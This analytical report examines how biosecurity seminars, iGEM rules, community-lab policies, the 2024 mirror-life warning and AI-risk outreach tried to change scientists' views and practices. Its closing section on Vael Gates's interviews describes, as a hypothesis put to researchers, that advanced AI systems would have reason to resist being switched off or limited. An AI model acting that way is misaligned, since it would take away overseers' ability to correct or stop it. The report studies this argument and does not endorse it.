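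By August 2006 the organisers had held 12 seminars in the United States, seven in South Africa, four in the Netherlands and two in Finland. They treated how easy the seminars were to arrange as a rough measure of interest. In the Netherlands, only four of the eight planned seminars had taken place, although the national academy endorsed them and a research grant covered the travel costs. In South Africa, which had recently had an offensive biological weapons programme, a researcher who had studied that programme used her university contacts to set up seven seminars in two weeks. They drew 249 people. Audiences there were unusually one-sided, and two audiences strongly favoured the proposed policies while three strongly opposed them.

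The number of seminars eventually passed 100, in at least fifteen countries. *Biological Security Education Needs Constant and Systematic Promotion*, a 2024 review by Millett, Dando and Shang, dates ninety of them to 2005, but the earlier counts add up to only about fifty by the summer of 2006.

Both early papers report what participants said during the sessions. On Kirkpatrick's four levels of training evaluation, these comments are evidence about reaction, which was favourable, and a baseline for measuring learning later. Rappert and colleagues recognised that making well-meaning scientists aware of a danger would be much easier than getting them to change what they do.

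### Evaluations at American laboratories and European universities

In autumn 2006, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory ran similar sessions for the US Department of Energy at nine of the department's national laboratories. They covered the treaty, dual-use research and codes of conduct. *Education and Outreach in the Life Sciences* (Burbank, John and colleagues, 2008) describes how the laboratory followed up two years later to find out what effect they had had. The team emailed 202 people who had attended or served as contacts at the laboratories, and 29 messages bounced. Fifteen people joined three telephone focus groups of five, one each for scientists, managers and members of biological safety review committees. Three others sent comments. The team also invited people to complete a short survey, but the 2008 report analyses the focus groups.

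Participants said the 2006 session was the only training on these subjects that their laboratory had given them. Most groups divided fairly evenly over whether awareness had risen in the past few years. Those who thought it had mentioned the session, but also news stories, clients' requirements and the anthrax attacks, so it is hard to tell how much the session contributed. The scientists also said that closer oversight by the safety committees generally changed their paperwork and planning rather than the research itself. The committees may not have looked for misuse very often. One member doubted that they considered dual use outside work with the most dangerous agents, "unless it's really so obvious".

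This evidence covers how participants reacted to the seminars and some of what they said they had learned. Fewer than one in ten of those invited took part, and they were probably among the more interested. The laboratory that ran the sessions also evaluated them. These weaknesses would tend to make the seminars look better than they were, which makes the lukewarm verdict more believable.

Members of the focus groups expected few researchers to take voluntary training, because busy people would do it only if they were personally interested or required to. They suggested adding it to the annual safety course or having the NIH make it a condition of funding. But they opposed a compulsory code of conduct, and almost all feared that even a voluntary one would lead to regulation.

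In Europe, the Italian organisation Landau Network-Centro Volta and a research centre at Bradford wrote a teaching module on biosecurity and tested it at several universities. *Fostering the Biosecurity Norm* reports that students and lecturers were generally unaware of the issue but interested in discussing it. It also calls for new ways to measure whether such teaching reduces the danger, something the tests did not show.

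Mancini cites a comparison of what students learned at six European seminars in one series. Students at the two seminars with the most group work were considerably more likely to define the dual-use dilemma correctly than students at the four that relied more on lectures. The students were not randomly assigned to the formats, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gap.

He also tried to test whether students could apply what they had learned. Twenty-five master's students on a neuroscience module each wrote a thousand-word essay on one of two subjects. Twenty described their country's position on the treaties against chemical and biological weapons. Only five took the harder option, a case of possible misuse and ways to prevent it, which was closer to the judgement they would need in a laboratory. Mancini and a colleague marked the essays separately, and the averages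 were 83 out of 100 for knowledge and 79 for critical thinking.

The professors Mancini interviewed described two further changes in behaviour. One said that students who used to report no ethical problems in research projects now offered plenty of suggestions. Another had started asking people to record what they put into and took out of a laboratory freezer, so that missing items would be noticed. The laboratory handled only mild pathogens. The professor could make this small change at once because the laboratory was their own. Mancini concedes that results on behaviour and on risk itself "are still scarce".

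### Why awareness stays low

None of these studies tested the same people several years apart, so they cannot show how quickly individuals forget. Turnover alone probably causes some loss, because students graduate, staff change jobs, and each new intake of biologists starts with whatever its own courses provide. Interest prompted by public events also fades. The American focus groups said that interest prompted by the 2001 attacks was already waning in 2008.

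Millett and colleagues find that awareness among life scientists remains low despite two decades of courses, fellowships, textbooks, podcasts and comics. Over 6,000 people have taken a free online course on the subject. But lecturers have little room in the timetable, many lack the expertise to teach it, and some doubt that biologists need it. The projects tend to be small and short, and no central body collects their results, so organisers have trouble learning from one another.

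Government spending helps explain this. Members of the Global Partnership, an international group that funds work against weapons of mass destruction, put over $1.6 billion into 311 biological security projects between 2017 and 2022. More than 80 of the projects included training in laboratory biosafety and biosecurity. Thirty included some teaching about dual-use issues or responsible science, and seven of those focused mainly on students or young professionals. Together, the seven cost less than $4 million, under 0.25% of the $1.6 billion.

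The review makes a good case that the teaching has been thin, but it gives weaker evidence that more teaching would work. Dando and Millett, who co-wrote it, have a stake in the answer, since Dando ran the original seminars and Millett's company helped to produce the online course. The review also cites a 2022 survey that found no significant improvement in biologists' knowledge, but the endnote leads to the paper on the original seminars, which doesn't help to check the claim.

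Biologists may also lose interest because they see so few cases. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* notes that the United States greatly increased its spending on biodefence research after 2001, often on the kind of work most likely to cause concern. Yet reviewers identified very few worrying projects, and the same few experiments kept coming up. Dangerous projects may be rare, or reviewers may have no agreed way of weighing benefits against harms and let most projects through. In either case, researchers who repeatedly hear about the mousepox experiment may reasonably conclude that the problem lies elsewhere.

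People who work with dangerous organisms are a partial exception. In a discussion project described in *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research*, Swiss researchers who handled harmful infectious agents said they already considered biosecurity when designing experiments. Participants thought awareness was low outside such work and parts of synthetic biology, even among biosafety officers and institute managers.

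A more recent survey suggests that the gap between concern and habit matters more than a lack of concern. In *Unmet Expectations*, Greene, Relman and Palmer (2025) surveyed researchers who manipulate DNA or RNA at a leading American university. They invited 347 people in early 2022, received 183 responses, and kept 127 after removing those who rushed or failed an attention check. They randomly assigned each person questions about laboratory accidents, deliberate misuse of the laboratory's materials, or the release of information others might misuse. Respondents reported how often they considered that risk and how often a typical scientist in their field should.

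Most respondents considered the risks less often than they thought a typical scientist should. For deliberate misuse, only one of 24 postdoctoral researchers, students and staff met that standard, and the most common answer in this junior group was that they never or almost never thought about it. One of seven professors met the standard. For accidents, four of 19 in the junior group and three of six professors did. Yet large majorities agreed that considering the risks was their responsibility, even if unofficially, with 82% agreeing for deliberate misuse and 93% for the release of information.

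These researchers had accepted the main idea of an awareness campaign without acting on it. Training may explain part of the difference between the risks, since 70% had received some on accidents but only 13% on deliberate misuse and 7% on the release of information. Respondents also mentioned the burden of managing risks, and most thought career incentives either discouraged attention to risk or made no difference. The subgroups are very small and come from a single university. Most respondents worked with fairly safe organisms and saw little potential for harm in their own laboratories, so some of the neglect may be sensible, although they chose the standard themselves and could have set it lower.

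### iGEM's forms and lists

Organisers who control something that researchers want can make safety a condition of getting it. The International Genetically Engineered Machine (iGEM) competition does this with students in synthetic biology, the design of organisms with new functions, often from standard genetic parts. The competition grew out of a 2003 course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, according to *Meeting report*. Teams usually plan a project in the spring, carry it out over the summer, and present it at the Jamboree in the autumn. Participants get a kit of genetic parts and access to companies that make DNA. *iGEM 2021* (Moon, 2022) reports that the 2021 competition had 350 projects and 7,314 participants.

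Each team has to pass several checks. *Building biosecurity for synthetic biology* says the competition's leaders and judges review every team's materials and planned experiments. A Safety and Security Committee examines the projects further, and a commercial partner screens them for hazards.

iGEM's rules on gene drives show how these checks should work for a risky project. A gene drive is a genetic element that passes to more than the usual half of an organism's offspring, so it could spread through a wild population if a few animals escaped. *iGEM and Gene Drives* describes the procedure. iGEM's written policy is that any team considering such research should consult the committee. Its "white list" specifies what needs prior approval, including experiments likely to bias inheritance in this way, so a team that has never heard the term "gene drive" might still recognise its own plan there.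 Every team also completes a safety and security form twice a season, declaring whether it is doing anything that needs approval. A team that conceals a gene drive may be disqualified.

iGEM does not rely on honesty alone, because it knows that many teams are unaware of the rules or fail to follow them. Teams therefore have to describe their work in other places too, including a general project description, and reviewers read these accounts for safety concerns. A team that leaves something off the form may reveal it while trying to impress the judges.

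This arrangement avoids some of the seminars' problems. The rules apply to a specific project while the team is still working on it, so students do not have to remember a lecture and recognise its relevance years later. Each year's teams meet the same requirements, whether or not anyone has won a grant to send a speaker. The organisers can also disqualify a team, which would be a serious loss after most of a year's work, although this also gives a team that has already broken a rule a reason to keep quiet. Sundaram notes that an AI conference later required researchers to reflect on a paper's social effects in order to submit it.

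In Baum's terms these are extrinsic measures. Many of the students seem to know little about the danger. Millett and colleagues cite a 2022 survey that used iGEM as a case study, in which only 41% of respondents understood what "dual-use" meant. More than half said their universities did not teach the subject, although over half were worried about the misuse of biology and wanted to learn more. A student can declare an organism correctly without knowing why the declaration is required. A correct declaration is enough to catch a listed hazard, but it may not help with a danger that no list includes.

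iGEM has tried teaching as well. In 2021 it introduced workshops on dual-use research, and 15 teams that year identified such risks in their own projects. One of them did so after attending an iGEM workshop, and three more had been to similar events run by local associations, according to *Awareness of the dual-use dilemma in scientific research*. The other eleven apparently found the risk in some other way, possibly through the forms or a supervisor. These figures don't show whether the workshops worked. To judge that, one would need to know how many teams attended and found nothing, and whether their projects contained anything to find.

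The evidence that iGEM's rules change behaviour is therefore mixed. Teams complete forms and submit plans that they would probably not have written otherwise, which is a modest change in practice. But the organisers admit that many teams overlook the rules, so full compliance can't be assumed. It is harder to say whether students' experiments are safer as a result, because universities have their own safety rules and many teams might never have chosen a dangerous project. The best evidence would be the number of projects the committee altered or refused, and a comparison with student projects outside the competition. iGEM's records could help with the first. *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects* already draws on real past projects, whose risks 49 recent participants and 18 experts were asked to assess.

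The rules also stop applying when the season ends, and a former participant who joins a university laboratory may have a supervisor who never mentions misuse. iGEM has a programme that introduces former participants to meetings of the weapons convention and similar forums, in the hope that their interest will last.

### Membership rules in community laboratories

Many community biology laboratories have members accept a code of ethics. Laboratories can also set conditions for using their benches. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* reports that BioCurious, in Silicon Valley, requires everyone to take a safety orientation before working in its wet laboratory, whatever their qualifications or experience. This avoids having to decide who is experienced enough to skip it. Members may use organisms on an approved list. To use any others, they must apply to a safety committee, which can approve,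 modify or reject the experiment.

The wider movement of amateur biologists has softer rules. DIYbio.org, a network for people who do biology outside institutions, worked with the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, on a draft code that stresses transparency, safety and peaceful purposes. The code is voluntary, whereas BioCurious can refuse an experiment in its own laboratory. In January 2013 DIYbio.org also opened a website where anyone could put questions to a biosafety officer. This gave amateurs access to advice that university biologists can usually get at work.

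These rules show what the laboratories expect of their members, but they are weak evidence that anyone acts differently. People who join a laboratory with strict rules may already be careful, and most amateur projects are simple. A record of the experiments that BioCurious's committee rejected or changed would be stronger evidence, especially if it showed what the members did next, since someone whose experiment is rejected could try it at home. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* suggests that this would often fail, because amateurs struggle with even basic experiments when they lack the practical knowledge that trained biologists gain from laboratory work.

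## Mirror life and the scientists who warned against building it

In December 2024, 38 scientists, several of whom had once hoped to build mirror bacteria, asked their colleagues not to create them. Nobody had made any, and the scientists expected that nobody could for at least a decade. In their *Science* article, *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) wrote that most of them had doubted the danger at first but had become deeply concerned. A 299-page technical report came out with the article.

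### Why a mirror bacterium might have few enemies

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image versions, like a left and a right hand, a property chemists call chirality. Known life builds its DNA from right-handed units and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror organism would use the opposite version of every such molecule. It could not evolve from existing life, because all the molecules would have to reverse at once, so it could only come from a laboratory.

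Handedness matters because biological molecules recognise one another by shape, and a mirror-image molecule may not fit where the ordinary one does, just as a left hand does not fit a right-handed glove. Immune cells detect invaders with receptors that fit ordinary molecules, and those receptors might not bind to a mirror bacterium. Experiments have shown that mirror proteins are hard to cut up, a step that normally precedes an immune response, and do not reliably provoke antibodies. Ordinary bacteria regularly enter the body through small breaks in the skin and gut, and the immune system clears them. Adamala and colleagues fear that mirror bacteria would enter the same way and then multiply unchecked. Since many species rely on similar defences, one kind of mirror bacterium might infect people, animals and plants.

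Outside the body, viruses kill a large share of bacteria. Jack Szostak, a Nobel prizewinning chemist and one of the authors, told Harvard Magazine (*The Dangers of Mirror Life*, 2025) that he was completely certain mirror bacteria would resist these viruses. Amoebae and other predators might swallow mirror bacteria but not be able to digest them. With few enemies, the bacteria could spread like an invasive species and keep reinfecting nearby organisms.

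The authors are less certain about the rest of this chain than about the viruses. They "cannot rule out" lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. Michael Kay, a biochemist in the group, said the group lacked the information to estimate the risk definitively, according to IFLScience. The authors still concluded that nobody should create mirror organisms without compelling evidence that they would be safe, because the benefits looked small and the harm could be irreversible.

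They also rejected biological containment, the solution that made agreement possible at the 1975 Asilomar meeting. A weakened mirror bacterium might escape its limits through evolution or human error, and another group could later make a version without those limits.

### From a funded project to a private investigation

The central argument was more than thirty years old. In 1992, after researchers in California made a mirror-image protein, two chemists at Purdue University wrote that escaped mirror life would have built-in immunity to attack from normal life. According to McCarty and Moorhouse in *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, the chemists advised anyone thinking of making mirror life to expect trouble from the public and from other scientists. Synthetic biologists did not seriously examine the danger because the technology seemed far away.

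In February 2019, about thirty synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest bold projects for the US National Science Foundation. They chose mirror bacteria, which might manufacture long-lasting drugs and reveal something about the origin of life. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) gives the fullest history of what followed. John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute, a leading builder of synthetic cells, recalled that everybody at the meeting thought the idea was cool and that none of them was an immunologist or an infectious disease specialist. The foundation then funded a team that included Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota. McCarty and Moorhouse put the grant at $3 million, while Zadeh, in *The Doomsday Organism*, puts the total at around $4 million. Public funders in China and Germany also supported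 mirror biology.

The concern that eventually spread came from outside this project. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had helped invent a method of making gene drives and then argued for limits on their use. Accounts differ on whether he was the first to worry about mirror life. Ornes reports that someone at Open Philanthropy had suggested looking into it, and that the organisation began funding Esvelt's work on biosecurity in 2019. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is a grant-maker close to effective altruism. Zimmer (2024) writes in The New York Times that Esvelt took his own concern to Open Philanthropy. Both accounts may be partly true, since Esvelt had vaguely wondered about the risk before. In both, Open Philanthropy was already worried about catastrophic risks when it backed the first serious look at mirror life.

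Esvelt was not an expert in all the relevant fields, so he consulted people who were. In February 2022, at a restaurant outside Washington, he described the problem to David Relman, a Stanford specialist in microbes and infectious disease, hoping Relman would find a mistake. Relman found none and took the problem to ecologists, immunologists and other microbiologists he knew well. He hoped one of them had already considered the idea and could explain what was wrong with it. The idea was new to all of them, at least in part, and nobody could reassure him.

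Relman and Szostak then worked with a group that included Adamala to see whether anyone could make a convincing case that mirror life was safe. By early 2024 this had become an organised investigation. The group asked experts to disprove the hypothesis that mirror cells would threaten human existence.

Some of them changed their minds because of details in their own fields. Timothy Hand, an immunologist at the University of Pittsburgh, first thought the handedness of a bacterium would make no difference, because mammals can make antibodies against any shape. He became worried when he considered the earlier steps of the immune response, in which immune cells detect and seize an invader with molecules that are themselves handed. Glass went through the arguments and counterarguments with Relman and a structural biologist from Open Philanthropy. He began to feel ill as he realised where twenty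 years of his own work might lead. Adamala said she was embarrassed not to have raised the danger herself.

This was persuasion, an intrinsic measure in Baum's terms. Unlike the audiences at Dando and Rappert's seminars, each specialist received a claim that he or she was unusually well placed to refute. Trying and failing to refute it probably convinced them more than a lecture would have.

### Why the group worked in private, and what the long report added

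For almost three years, the discussion stayed mostly in small private meetings. In the second half of 2024, the group briefed the White House, the National Security Agency, American science funders, the United Nations, and the British and Singaporean governments. It reached the Chinese government indirectly. Glass said the group was trying not to "blindside anybody". A few weeks before publication, he also told a committee of synthetic biology professionals, who had to keep the news to themselves.

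Privacy had other advantages, whether or not the group planned them. Researchers could change their minds more easily because they had not yet taken a public position. If someone had found a fatal flaw in the argument, the group could have dropped it without having alarmed anyone or inspired misuse. But most outsiders could examine the argument only after 38 people had signed it. People complained about the closed guest list at Asilomar for a similar reason.

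The article in *Science* fills three pages, too few to set out the evidence from so many fields. The technical report covered the feasibility of mirror bacteria and their possible effects on immune systems and ecosystems in enough detail for a plant biologist or an immunologist to check the relevant part. It also considered countermeasures, such as releasing mirror-image viruses to attack the bacteria. In a passage that Hanks quotes, the report concluded that this could shrink the bacterial population but had "little realistic prospect" of averting the harm. The added detail did not remove the uncertainty, and McCarty and Moorhouse note that "may" and "possible" appear in the report hundreds of times.

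### Can a warning help someone to cause the harm?

One of Nathan and Hyams's interviewees feared that public warnings can guide people who want to cause harm, and the mirror-life group had to take that fear seriously. Two of the group's members wrote in Think Global Health that an extremist group trying to cause as much harm as possible might want mirror bacteria. According to Zadeh, George Church, a Harvard geneticist who also signed the article, thought that a "sufficiently mischievous" person could already start from the published research.

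However, silence would not have hidden much, because the idea had been in print since 1992 and governments were openly funding steps towards it. The technical report argued that, if nobody raised serious concerns, ordinary well-meaning research would probably lead to mirror life eventually. A private warning could have reached the few teams working on it in 2024, but not every student who might take up the idea later. It also could not have established a public norm or persuaded legislators to act. McCarty and Moorhouse argue that when the possible harm is large enough, publicity is sensible despite the uncertainty because it gives people time to change course.

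The strongest reason to think the group was right to publish is that governments had time to respond. Nobody who read the report in 2024 could build a mirror bacterium. The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* (2025) gives an estimate of ten to thirty years and about half a billion dollars to make one. Governments therefore had years to act before a malicious reader could. They had no such time after the mousepox result, because other virologists could try to repeat the experiment as soon as they read about it. Still, the report will remain public as the technology gets easier, so the decision to publish will look worse if nobody uses the time to make rules.

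### What stopped after December 2024

The clearest change in practice came from the researchers. Zimmer reported on the day of publication that Adamala and her colleagues had decided to abandon their work on mirror cells. In 2025 two writers in Think Global Health said that, to the best of their team's knowledge, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had halted. BBC Science Focus also reports that no group is known to be working towards mirror organisms. These accounts, like those of the 1974 moratorium, do not mention laboratory inspections.

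Little work stopped. The 2019 funding had paid for tools and preliminary experiments, and scientists could not yet build even an ordinary bacterium entirely from nonliving parts. American research grants rarely last much longer than five years, so by late 2024 the team was probably giving up future work more than money it already had. The decision counts as a change in practice because people dropped a project they had wanted to pursue. But a mirror bacterium was still far off, so any reduction in danger lies in the future and depends on other researchers avoiding the work too.

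One disputed line of work continued. Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, has spent a decade trying to build a mirror-image version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins. He wants to use it to produce drugs and has not proposed building a mirror organism with it. In 2025 he wrote that his laboratory was still years from success.

According to Ornes, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and other large philanthropic organisations had announced by April 2026 that they would not fund research leading to a mirror microorganism. Public funders matter more because they paid for most of the known work before 2024.

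### Conferences and policy steps in 2025 and 2026

Scientists had an early chance to endorse the warning at the anniversary meeting at Asilomar in February 2025. One of the appeals from the meeting was that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly showed that it would not pose severe risks. By April, 96 experts from more than twenty countries had signed it, according to Zadeh. The authors also took their case to the US National Academies, which had begun an independent study. Slides dated 3 April on the website of the National Academies (2025) give the recommendation without the condition: "Mirror life should not be created".

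To continue the discussion, several authors helped found a nonprofit called the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, with money from Coefficient Giving, the Sloan Foundation and others. On 12 and 13 June 2025 it held a conference with the Institut Pasteur in Paris. More than 150 experts attended, according to a news aggregator (Particle.news, *Scientists Renew Push to Ban 'Mirror Life' Research After New Warning*). The chair of the institute's ethics committee said afterwards that research to create mirror life "should not be pursued" (Institut Pasteur, 2025). Later that year an annual conference on synthetic cells in Manchester also discussed mirror life (Gizmodo, *Scientists Gather to Confront the Doomsday Risks of ‘Mirror Life’*, 2025).

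UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, then recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror-life cells. In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisory board called on scientists to define clear red lines and establish policies well before the technology becomes feasible. According to *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, an article on the Russian-language news site KZ24, the research organisation RAND proposed a strategy in July to prevent anyone anywhere from creating mirror life, and a conference took place in Singapore on 28 September.

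Recommendations like these are not binding. In a Financial Times opinion article, Glass called for laws against creating mirror life, and Filippa Lentzos, a biosecurity specialist at King's College London, told Zadeh that a halt needs "something with teeth". She would rely on funders and academic publishers to enforce it, because a scientist who can't get money or publish papers has no career. She also said that a temporary halt can fail. In 2017, the US National Institutes of Health lifted a three-year pause on certain experiments with potential pandemic viruses, and a batch of papers appeared at once. It looked to her as though the work had continued during the pause.

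### Doubts about the danger and the proposed limits

Some scientists think the immunological argument overstates the danger. They point out that glycans, a group of carbohydrates, occur in both left- and right-handed forms, even in organisms that cause disease, and that the immune system can recognise both. British government advisers noted that a reversed structure might help a bacterium evade immunity but also hinder some of the ways bacteria infect cells, according to KZ24. The scientists who warned against mirror life reply that a mirror bacterium may not need special means of attack if nothing stops it from growing inside its host.

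Andrew Ellington, a biochemist at the University of Texas, doubts that a mirror organism could grow well. He argues that it would face fierce competition and be unable to eat most of what other organisms eat. Sebastian Oehm, one of the authors, replies that some nutrients have no handedness and are common enough to support growth. He accepts that growth would be slow but expects the bacteria to multiply faster than they die.

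Much of this disagreement is about quantities, such as how much of an immune response would fail, that nobody can measure directly without making the organism. The authors and some of their critics agree that studying how immune systems react to individual mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce, would partly solve this problem. Esvelt told Ornes that no one had meaningfully challenged the hypothesis. That seems unfair to the glycan argument, but no critic has yet answered the technical report at comparable length.

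Other critics think mirror life has received too much priority. Ellington ranks it at about "position 382" on his list of threats to humanity and asks why it should get attention so soon after a real pandemic. Alexander Titus, a member of a US commission on biotechnology, said that biosecurity advocates risked becoming the boy who cried wolf. Zadeh links the dispute to longtermism, the view that people living in the distant future matter greatly, which can make even a very unlikely extinction seem urgent. These are reasonable arguments about how to allocate money and attention, but weaker arguments for allowing anyone to build mirror bacteria, because nobody is building them now and a ban would have little downside.

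A ban could do more harm if it spread to neighbouring research. Enzymes in the body do not easily break down mirror-image proteins, so these proteins could make long-lasting drugs. Adamala and colleagues asked for no new restrictions on mirror molecules made for purposes like this. But they wanted to prevent the production of certain key components of a mirror cell, and to consider monitoring the purchase of some materials. Adamala would rule out making mirror ribosomes, because she thinks they would bring a living mirror cell much closer. Zhu would allow them and insists on distinguishing mirror-image molecular biology from mirror-image life.

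Zhu's side has some reason to worry that the limits on research will expand. At the end of 2025, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund warned that other kinds of research might inadvertently make mirror life possible, and urged further action. The warning may well be correct, since a rule against the final step would come too late if all the earlier steps had become routine. But acting on it may require researchers who never intended to make an organism to give up some of their work.

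### Why this warning spread quickly

The Purdue chemists made much the same point in 1992 and changed very little, whereas researchers abandoned their projects less than three years after Esvelt's conversation with Relman. The later warning had more effect partly because the technology had advanced enough for people to take it seriously. It also reached people who could act on it. Esvelt and Relman were concerned but had no control over the work, the position that Nathan and Hyams describe, until they persuaded Adamala and Glass, who could decide what their own laboratories did next. So few teams were pursuing mirror cells that a handful of such decisions accounted for most of the known work.

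The scientists who gave up the goal were also credible when they warned against it. Adamala had nothing obvious to gain by declaring her own project too dangerous. The other signatories included two Nobel laureates and 16 members of national academies, and they came from enough fields that a sceptical immunologist or ecologist could find a respected colleague on the list. Open Philanthropy was involved, and if only its staff and grantees had signed, the warning might have been easier to dismiss as the concern of one movement.

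Researchers could give up the goal of making mirror bacteria more easily because its benefits were distant. No company was selling a product that depended on mirror bacteria, and no patients were waiting for one. Researchers could still make a living working on mirror molecules or ordinary synthetic cells.

The warning spread much less widely outside this circle. Laurie Zoloth, a bioethicist who had heard the news before publication, expected a public outcry and was shocked when there was none. In October 2025 Zadeh attended a talk on mirror life at the iGEM competition. A poll showed that most of the audience had heard the term only briefly or not at all, while about a third had read about it extensively. The audience had chosen to attend the talk, so awareness across the event was probably lower.

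Companies might be able to make valuable drugs with a working mirror ribosome, so restraint would mean giving up more potential profit. Glass can imagine a company proposing to build mirror life and promising to keep it contained.

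## Persuading machine-learning researchers by conference and conversation

Machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data, is much too large a field for the heads of a few laboratories to end most of the known work, as they could with mirror cells. For its latest survey of the field, the research group AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses belonging to people who had published in six leading conferences and journals in a single year, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site. People who wanted machine-learning researchers to take catastrophic risk seriously used conferences, open letters and famous names to make the subject respectable, and some also talked to researchers one at a time.

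### From a taxi in Copenhagen to a one-sentence statement

In 2011 the philosopher Huw Price shared a taxi to a conference dinner in Copenhagen with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who also invested in AI companies. Tallinn told him he spent much of his time trying to persuade people to pay more attention to AI's risk to humanity. Hebden (2015), in *Playing with Technological Dominoes*, writes that Price was startled to hear this from someone so successful in the computer industry. Price later brought Tallinn together with Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, and the three agreed to set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. An existential risk is one that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future. The Centre's website went up in June 2012.

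The founders knew the subject could sound eccentric. Price said they had deliberately filled the advisory board with extremely well-respected people to counter "any perception of flakiness". Its members included Stephen Hawking and leading figures in AI, synthetic biology and economics. In Baum's terms this was an intrinsic measure, since it relied on respected messengers. The Centre also invited critics and practitioners to debate in front of an audience. In early 2015, an epidemiologist who thought experiments on the spread of bird flu were too dangerous debated a biologist who had co-authored one of the studies.

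By then Price thought that AI risk had become much more mainstream in two years, partly because of the Centre, though he was not a neutral judge. The Centre was still mainly a network of contacts, and its first three postdoctoral researchers were due that summer. *Superintelligence*, a widely read book on the same danger by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, had also come out in 2014. The Centre may well have helped make AI risk more mainstream, but nobody can say how much.

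In January 2015 researchers met in Puerto Rico to discuss the safe development of AI. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield 2020) calls the conference a landmark. It led to a research agenda and to an open letter in favour of safe and beneficial AI, which over 8,000 people signed. The Future of Life Institute, the young nonprofit that published the letter, then gave out research grants. Signing a letter takes little effort. The agenda and the grants probably did more to change what people worked on, because they offered machine-learning researchers specific problems and money for solving them.

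Two years later, AI researchers held their own conference at Asilomar. Several thousand AI researchers signed the resulting Asilomar AI Principles, and other groups followed with more than a dozen sets of their own. The principles set out aims and values, and nobody had to stop a project to sign them, unlike the geneticists' 1975 agreement, which had restricted particular experiments.

In March 2023, many leading figures, including some AI scientists, signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model (Price, 2023, *Big Bang, Low Bar*). None of the leading companies paused. In May, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement calling on the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*,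 the statement's signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Daniela Amodei of Anthropic and Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind.

These signatures made the concern hard to dismiss as fringe. But the sentence contained no specific recommendations, which probably made it easier to sign. Unlike Adamala, who gave up her work on mirror cells, the company leaders who signed in 2023 kept training more capable models.

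### Employees who were hard to replace

Belfield, who worked at the Cambridge centre, argued that AI researchers had unusual power over their employers because companies struggled to replace them. In 2018, specialists with little or no industry experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year in salary and stock. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, said in 2019 that researchers "individually have a lot of power" because demand for them exceeded supply, and advised them to avoid companies whose aims they disliked.

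Some had already used this power together. In April 2018 about 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, an AI contract with the US Department of Defense, and in June Google said it would not renew the contract. Also in April, 50 researchers said they would boycott the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology because they feared that one of its centres was helping an arms company build autonomous weapons. The institute soon said it would not work on such weapons. Google changed its practice and lost business as a result, but both cases concerned military work. Belfield's examples on safety are letters, principles and new research groups, and in none of them did employees stop a company from training a model because it might cause a catastrophe.

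Even at Google, employees had to start applying pressure again with each project. Two employees who circulated a letter against a censored Chinese search engine later that year complained of "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole". Staff at AI companies were still writing open letters in 2026.

Belfield also describes AI researchers as an epistemic community, a term from political science for a network of recognised experts who share beliefs about how their subject works and want similar policies. Nuclear weapons scientists and strategists formed one before the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences. Such networks persuade best when an issue is new and uncertain, when their members know the people in charge, and when the main decisions still look technical. AI researchers had these advantages around 2015. Belfield expected some of them to weaken as the terms of debate became fixed and the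 subject grew political. He also thought a bigger field, whose members had not all spent years attending the same small conferences, might agree on less.

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) study a narrower community whose core ideas are effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety. They trace how its members develop and spread these ideas through careers advice, web forums, AI forecasts, research papers and prize competitions. Of these, only the papers are a routine part of most researchers' lives. According to the announcement of Ahmed's talk at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, members have spread through companies, universities and policy organisations, and so will keep their influence on debates about AI.

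Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk avoided academia's problems by building their own intellectual ecosystem, but may also have lost some of academia's strengths. They probably lost part of their audience as well. Someone who reads conference papers but not the forums might hear their arguments only secondhand or in caricature.

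### Vael Gates's 97 interviews

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers and put the arguments to them directly, according to the project's website, *Interviews*. Ninety-two were chosen at random from people who had submitted papers in 2021 to NeurIPS or ICML, two of the main machine-learning conferences, and five came from recommendations. This sample is much more representative than Nathan and Hyams's fifteen interviewees, although researchers could still decline to take part.

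Each conversation lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Gates asked when, if ever, the researcher expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely meaning AI that could do every job people now do. They then discussed two arguments. The first, the alignment argument, is that highly intelligent systems will fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The second, the argument from instrumental incentives, is that such systems will have a reason to stop people from switching them off or limiting them, because either would prevent them from reaching their goals.

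Three-quarters of the researchers said at some point that humanity would eventually build AGI, but only about a third of this group expected it within fifty years. Another 22% said at some point that it would never happen, mostly because they did not see how current methods could produce it. Researchers who did not expect AGI at all rarely worried about it.

The researchers were fairly evenly split on both arguments. Those who rejected the alignment argument often thought that developers would solve the problem as a normal part of their work, or that testing would reveal any fault before release. Some pointed out that humans have badly aligned goals too. In response to the argument about switching systems off, people said that nobody would design an AI with an incentive to avoid being switched off, or that humans or other AI systems would monitor it. Seventeen said they worried more about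 people misusing AI. Many assumed that companies, governments or society were already dealing with the problem or soon would be. Nathan and Hyams had encountered the same attitude.

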